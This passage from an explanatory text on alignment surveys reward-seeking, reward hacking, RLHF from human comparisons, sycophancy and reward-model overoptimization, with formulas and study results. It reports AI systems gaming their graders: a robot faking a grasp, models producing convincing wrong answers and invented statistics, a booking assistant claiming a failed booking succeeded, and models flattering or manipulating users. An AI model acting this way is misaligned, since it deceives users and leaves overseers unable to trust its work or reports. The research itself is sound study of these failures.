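Højmark and colleagues also implanted the beliefs artificially, and Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that a model can endorse an implanted belief without the belief guiding its later learning as intended. If the beliefs had not taken hold, the two copies would probably have behaved alike, so the 78-point gap would be hard to explain. A small gap is less informative, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively to get reliable results.

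The style tests have their own weakness. A company's leadership probably doesn't have strong views on quotation marks, so a model might reasonably give them little weight. The promise test doesn't have this weakness because leadership wants honesty.

The evidence for growth comes from a single training run. The researchers examined several other explanations for the change, including that later checkpoints might be better at recalling the documents, and found that none accounted for it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust such documents. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

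### Rewarding good behavior

If the effects of rewarding bad behavior can spread, the effects of rewarding good behavior might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, and rewarded a model for showing these traits. The conversations were a small part of an otherwise ordinary training mix. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power.

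The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its behavior outside health. Harmful prompts affected it less, but it still responded just as well to helpful ones.

The researchers then trained a model that had the beneficial traits to give bad medical advice. Its behavior outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the difference.

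This is encouraging for designers who can't check a model's work, because they could reward honesty on questions they understand and hope it carries over to questions they don't. But a reward-seeker that recognized what the benchmarks measured would also score better on them. Measuring the grader gap before and after such training would help show whether the model had become more honest or better at guessing what graders like.

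### When good scores stop telling models apart

Suppose one in five candidate models pursues the grade and the others pursue the task. If both kinds pass an audit 95% of the time, one in five of the models that pass still pursues the grade, and the audit has not helped the designers tell which ones. Qi and colleagues report that their hacking model was very hard to identify as misaligned using ordinary alignment tests. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

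When the checker is reliable, it may not affect the work whether a model pursues the grade or tries to do the task itself. A model that pursues only the reward from Lean, a proof checker, still has to produce a valid proof. But if the grader is a person who can't follow the work, a model that pursues the grade does best by producing whatever that person will approve. Its scores can match those of a model that does the task properly, and the designers can't tell the two apart by inspecting the work.

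Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap throughout training. A sudden rise could mean that the grader has started to reward something the model considers unintended, possibly before anyone has found the hack.

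## A simulated backflip learned from human comparisons

When a task has no proof checker, test suite or measurement, a person usually has to grade the result. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a person's judgments to teach a simulated one-legged robot, called Hopper, to do backflips. A program moves Hopper by setting the force at each joint many times a second, and nobody could steer it through a flip by hand. But a person could watch two short clips and pick the one that looked more like a backflip.

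The researchers also tried writing a reward themselves, which took two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formula, which amounts to

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power is high when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. The robot trained on this reward flipped, but much less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. The formula has no term for landing upright, whereas a person comparing clips can prefer a clean landing without having thought of landings in advance.

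### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a person would find the robot's behavior. The reward model then served as the grader. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to earn more predicted reward.
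2. A program picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The person has to keep comparing clips throughout training, because the policy keeps reaching situations that the earlier clips didn't show. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on forever.

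To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to what a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards added up over each clip. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Elo ratings work much the same way.

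Training makes the person's choices more probable under this formula. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, the less likely choice. If the person picks clip 2, the update raises R₂ and lowers R₁. The formula also puts all clips on one scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

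People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. For a wrong answer on a pair whose reward totals differ by 10, this lowers the loss from 10 to about 3, so the mistake has less effect on the learned reward.

The researchers also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way saved effort in some tasks but worked worse than picking them at random in others.

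### An hour for a backflip, five for an Atari game

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the person watched about 45 minutes of behavior, roughly 1% of the robot's practice. With 800 comparisons, the researchers taught another robot to move forward on one leg.

To see how much performance the method loses, Christiano and colleagues also tried it on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system. Most of the comparisons came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For Atari games, the contractors also played the game for five minutes first. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons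 worked nearly as well as training on the real reward.

The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also ran a version in which a program, instead of a person, always chose the clip with the higher real score. This separates the limits of the method from people's mistakes.

| Game | Choices made by a program, compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|
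| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close, with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a great deal but never caught up |
| Enduro | Had similar difficulty learning |

In most games, training on people's choices worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. In Qbert it worked much worse, and the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a car-racing game, it worked better than training on the real score. An untrained driver rarely passes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people preferred clips that showed any progress toward passing. Their choices acted like the hints in reward shaping, but without the guarantee of potential-based hints. Each result with human comparisons comes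 from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

About 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. For this price, the designer no longer needs to do the task or define success in writing. The people who compared clips of Hopper had to recognize the better attempt from what the clip showed, but they didn't have to know which joint should move when.

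### A hand in front of the camera

In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators knew what grasping is, but a flat image didn't show how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

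The fix took little effort because somebody noticed the trick and could see what information was missing. Developers now use the same method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to train language models, with people comparing answers instead of clips. A trick is harder to notice when the output is a long argument or a complicated program.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors,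 had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in every setup, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

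| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading setup, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so they would have done better by flipping a coin.

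The trained reading model invented statistics, picked out fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and kept its arguments consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. They usually wrote three to five simple ones, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

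### Bugs in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut each story to its first few hundred tokens during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the removed text contained what the model needed to answer, so the model had little chance of being right. The reward models weren't given the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

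Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading setups with a newer model, the full story and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy improved little, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

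Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that common training software also truncates long inputs.

The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. A developer who can give the model and the grader the whole story should do so, and the new run suggests that the model then learns to read it. But the evaluators in the original study had the passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognize one, and both will happen on some problems when a designer trains a model at the edge of its ability.

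### Trained to please the user

Companies can also collect approval from users, who are unpaid and often judge an answer before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated shop. The assistant knows each product's features, and the shopper, played by a language model, has to ask about them. The shopper's true benefit is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

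Suppose the shopper wants an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest assistant leaves the shopper disappointed, with a benefit of 0. An assistant that claims one of the televisions is 8K gets a better rating, but the shopper's benefit is −1. As training on immediate ratings went on, the ratings rose and the true benefit fell below zero.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model trained in the same shop claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. The rate rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the feature was missing. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs and found that it had stopped reporting them but had mostly not become confused about the products.

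This can happen even when only a few users are easy to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A booking assistant learned to say that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave the others proper advice. A developer who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with those users.

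All three studies trained models on simulated ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI had a related problem with real users. An update caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, but it did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

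OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

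Models continued to flatter users after that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants still rated the flattering answers higher, so training on their ratings would have made the problem worse.

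### How a mild preference grows

Even a slight human preference for flattery can be enough to make it dominate a model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this effect through the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these preferences must score the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

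RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy that does best under both the reward and the penalty is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β at 5, the odds of the agreeing answer grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.41), or about 7.6. A model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time now agrees about 65% of the time, although the raters' preference was only 60 to 40.

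Shapira and colleagues then looked for such preferences in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the wrong answer became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Whether training increases flattery therefore depends on the question.

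One proposal is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to keep flattery from increasing. But the designer needs a way to detect such agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Better-paid, slower or expert evaluators

These evaluators may have been rushed, poorly motivated or unqualified, and a company could hire better ones. Whether that would help depends on what kept these evaluators from judging correctly.

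More pay helps if evaluators aren't trying. Wen and colleagues already paid $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and evaluators used the full three minutes. On programming, they took slightly longer over the trained model's work and still made more errors. Bonuses don't guarantee attention. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to evaluate summaries of long texts. Despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing a simple, visible attention check, only 24% passed.

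More time would probably have solved Wen and colleagues' reading task. The researchers knew the right answers because three to five people had worked on each question without a time limit. Reading 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes, so 10,000 careful judgments would take about 2,500 hours, compared with 500 hours at three minutes each. A large company could afford that. More time would probably also solve many programming problems, because evaluators could write better tests.

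More time doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the necessary information. Nobody could have judged the robot's grasp by watching the same video for longer, and the users of the booking assistant couldn't see the failed booking. Those evaluators needed another camera angle or access to the log. When the missing information is what happens next, the evaluator can wait for it. Liang and colleagues had a model simulate the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Training on these ratings raised the shopper's true benefit above zero, and a study with human participants also found an improvement. A simulation is quicker than waiting for the real outcome, but it is only as reliable as the simulator's predictions of the consequences.

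Experts help when their training lets them see the mistake. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), 21 PhD-level experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry looked for solutions that reached the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut. A panel of three AI judges caught only 61% of the 103 shortcuts the experts confirmed, and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. One expert labeled each solution and then reviewed the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how many shortcuts the experts missed. Experts also take longer to check better work, as DeepSeek found when its prover's mistakes became harder to spot.

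Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters would, because they share the misconceptions in those questions. Using independent raters would avoid this at little extra cost, but the researchers haven't tested the idea.

A designer who can hire only some careful evaluators could tell the model which ones are careful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training example with the strictness of its evaluator, then gives the finished model a label for a strict evaluator. On average, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, down from 47.9%, but the original flattery persisted in three of nine runs. The method also depends on the model adjusting its behavior to its grader, a tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured as a warning sign.

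None of this is enough for a task that no single person can fully understand, such as the transit system in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 table. A well-paid expert with a month to review a plan might still approve it because its summary was persuasive. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, so their results don't show how quickly the advantage of expertise shrinks as the work gets harder. For such tasks, the evaluator would need help with the judging itself, possibly from other AI systems.

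## A learned reward optimized too far

A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers only approximates their judgment, even if they never make a mistake. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, and as the policy changes, it must score answers less and less like the ones it learned from. *Overoptimization* is training so hard on a proxy reward that the true objective stops improving or gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens.

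### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take far too many ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

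They tried two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward used to update the language model.

To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the *KL divergence*, a kind of distance from the starting policy. It is the average of log [ p_new(y) / p_old(y) ] over the new policy's answers y, the same kind of average that persona-preserving regularization penalizes. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. A policy that always gives one answer, which the starting policy gave 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling,

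KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0. In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. The values depend on the method and the proxy. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these scores:

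| Answers to pick from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, when the program picks from about 147 answers. Picking the best of 10,000 means generating a thousand times as many answers as picking the best of 10, and the result is slightly worse. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

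Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

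*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model allows more optimization before the true score falls. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The curve peaks at

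d = e^(α/β − 1)

so a modest drop in β moves the peak a long way. If α is 1, lowering β from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from a d of about 7 to about 20.

More data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

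The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This may not be true of much stronger models, since some of Pan and colleagues' larger agents exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate a reward model.

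They found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the peak by only 41%. Their theory also implies that the safe KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 units.

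The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the gold model's choices. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a curve in log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

### Why the true score falls

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's Law, and one reason for it is that selecting on a noisy measure also selects its errors. Suppose that each answer's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also has an error in its favor. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a gain in proxy score that is real is

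variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average.

These errors make the proxy too optimistic, but they can't make the true score fall, because a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on errors that appear when the policy moves away from the answers in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may usually be better within the comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length. Going from one paragraph to three might improve an answer, but the proxy would give an even higher score for thirty. Past some point, the policy raises its proxy score by making its answers worse. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones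 would have been better.

### Why staying close may not be enough

RLHF usually includes a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less far, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

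Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of one larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme errors are not very rare.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can behave normally except for one answer in every t, which has an error above t. These rare answers add at least 1 to the average reward for any t. The KL divergence is about 0.08 when t is 100 and about 0.002 when t is 10,000, so the policy can keep its extra reward with almost no penalty by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. The same method can raise the average reward to any level without making the answers better than the starting policy's.

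This doesn't work with normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the same policy with t at 100 has a KL divergence of about 50, because the starting policy almost never gives such an answer. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

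Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a policy could exploit this easily. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the fall in the 2022 experiment. They think the errors in that experiment depended on quality, as in the example of length, where the answers that the proxy overrates most are also worse.

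The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might never produce them. A designer can also rule them out by capping the reward. For some tasks the cap would be a flaw, since a trading agent would receive no extra penalty for losses beyond it.

### Rubrics and AI judges

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often replace the learned reward model with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with a reference answer as a guide. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a common pitfall counts 0.9. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

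total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An answer that meets an essential and an important criterion but misses an optional one scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. In a second version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the second version scored up to 31% higher than a model whose judge had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. The same AI judge graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning that judge's grading patterns. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have known answers.

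The method works best when the rubric writer has reference answers. In a separate HealthBench comparison, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen them and 32.0% when it had not. Good reference answers may not exist for a task beyond the designers' own ability.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same judge and checked its decisions against three stronger models. At the first check in medical training, all three rejected 39%, by weight, of the criteria the judge had newly credited. By the end of training, they rejected 65%. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. With a stronger judge in training, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

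A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three checking models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. But when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong.

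*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall as in the 2022 experiment. As an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, its score from the training judge kept climbing to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The researchers also tested leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. On science questions, leaving out about half of each rubric reduced the decline after the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4.

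### Penalties written during training

A rubric written in advance can't list hacks that nobody has seen. Dynalize, a method from October 2026, adds them as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a learned reward model as the main source of reward. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and can add one new penalty. Another model checks every answer against the current penalties, and the reward becomes

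reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The program drops a penalty once a sample of answers no longer triggers it.

The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counseling and short stories. The counseling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. For each task, the researchers used a separate benchmark as a proxy for true quality.

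| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps | Average reward model score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Short stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Short stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward model score did worse on the benchmark. Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a person rating replies one at a time has no reason to object. The language model that writes the penalties can detect the pattern because it reads many answers together.

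Dynalize did not stop the decline completely, and the counseling benchmark is a proxy scored by an AI judge, which cannot determine whether a patient would be better off. In the main results, the judge was GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties, so the policy might have learned to fit that model's biases. Dynalize still scored higher when another model, Kimi-K3, was the judge, with a final score of 4.06 compared with 3.54 for the reward model alone.

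### Editing the reward model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method meant to repair the reward model itself. To test it, the researchers assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that had a particular flaw, such as made-up authority. Attorneys helped write the pairs on law, policy and compliance. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. One of them did so in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer left out a needed caveat.

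A reward model of this type turns an answer into a long list of numbers, then computes the score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. For each pair of answers that the reward model gets wrong, HARVE subtracts the good answer's numbers from the flawed answer's, then averages these differences across pairs. The average gives a direction in which answers get worse while their scores rise. HARVE then changes the weights so that they no longer reward movement in that direction. Removing the effect exactly would give the flawed and good answers in those pairs equal scores on average, so the researchers subtracted 1.1 to 2.5 times that amount.

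HARVE raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. It did 13.7 points better than retraining the reward models on similar examples, and it had much less effect on how they handled other flaws.

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited reward models, so their results show that the models score a fixed set of answers better, but not that they can withstand a policy that keeps finding new ones. An experiment by Baldo and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Their counseling reward model had been trained on roughly 30,000 examples. They added about 15,000 pairs based on the hacks that Dynalize had found, retrained the model, and trained a policy on the result. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the new hacks were different from the old ones.

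### When nobody can see the peak

Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold score, and the later experiments used stronger judges or benchmarks instead. No such score exists for a task that nobody can judge, so the designer sees only the proxy score, which rises both before and after the peak.

*Early stopping* means ending training before the true score falls, so the designer must know roughly where the peak is. The designer could find the peak on easier tasks that people can judge, then stop at the same KL divergence on the harder ones. The regular shape of the curves makes this plausible, but α and β might differ on the harder tasks, where the reward model has less relevant training data.

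Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. But the researchers needed those judges' scores to confirm that the signal worked. The signal also measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the stronger training judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, even though the checking models preferred the original model when they judged without the rubric.

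Researchers can practice detecting reward hacking by causing it deliberately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge so they could see when a policy began to exploit them. They also tried using an AI agent to find this moment in training logs. Biases that arise unintentionally might leave different traces.

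*Ensembles* combine several reward models, for example by using their average or lowest score. If three models score a strange answer 9, 2 and 3, the 9 is probably a mistake, and using the lowest score avoids rewarding the answer for it. Ensembles don't need a gold score. In one of the studies Aouad and colleagues cite, Eisenstein and others conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

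Disagreement among reward models exposes only the errors they don't share. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, averaging a thousand models reduces the typical error by only about 29%. Models trained on the same people's choices also learn those people's mistakes, so they may all give a high score to a wrong answer that is convincing enough to fool those people.

*Fresh labels* are new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, like the ones that people supplied throughout the backflip training. They address the main cause of the fall. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final score by

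β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. With α at 1, β at 0.25 and d at 10, one round would give a score of about 4.2 and four rounds about 7.7. They did not test the estimate. The retrained counseling model's failure doesn't refute the estimate, because that model was retrained only once, and its new pairs came from AI-written penalties and the old reward model's scores, with no new choices by psychologists.

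Of the three defenses, fresh labels are the most promising as long as people can still tell which answer is better. Raters who can't follow the work will keep choosing the same convincing mistakes, however recent the answers are. An AI judge could label harder tasks, but Yang and colleagues warn in their survey of training beyond human supervision that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stops improving.

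## Judges helped by other AI systems

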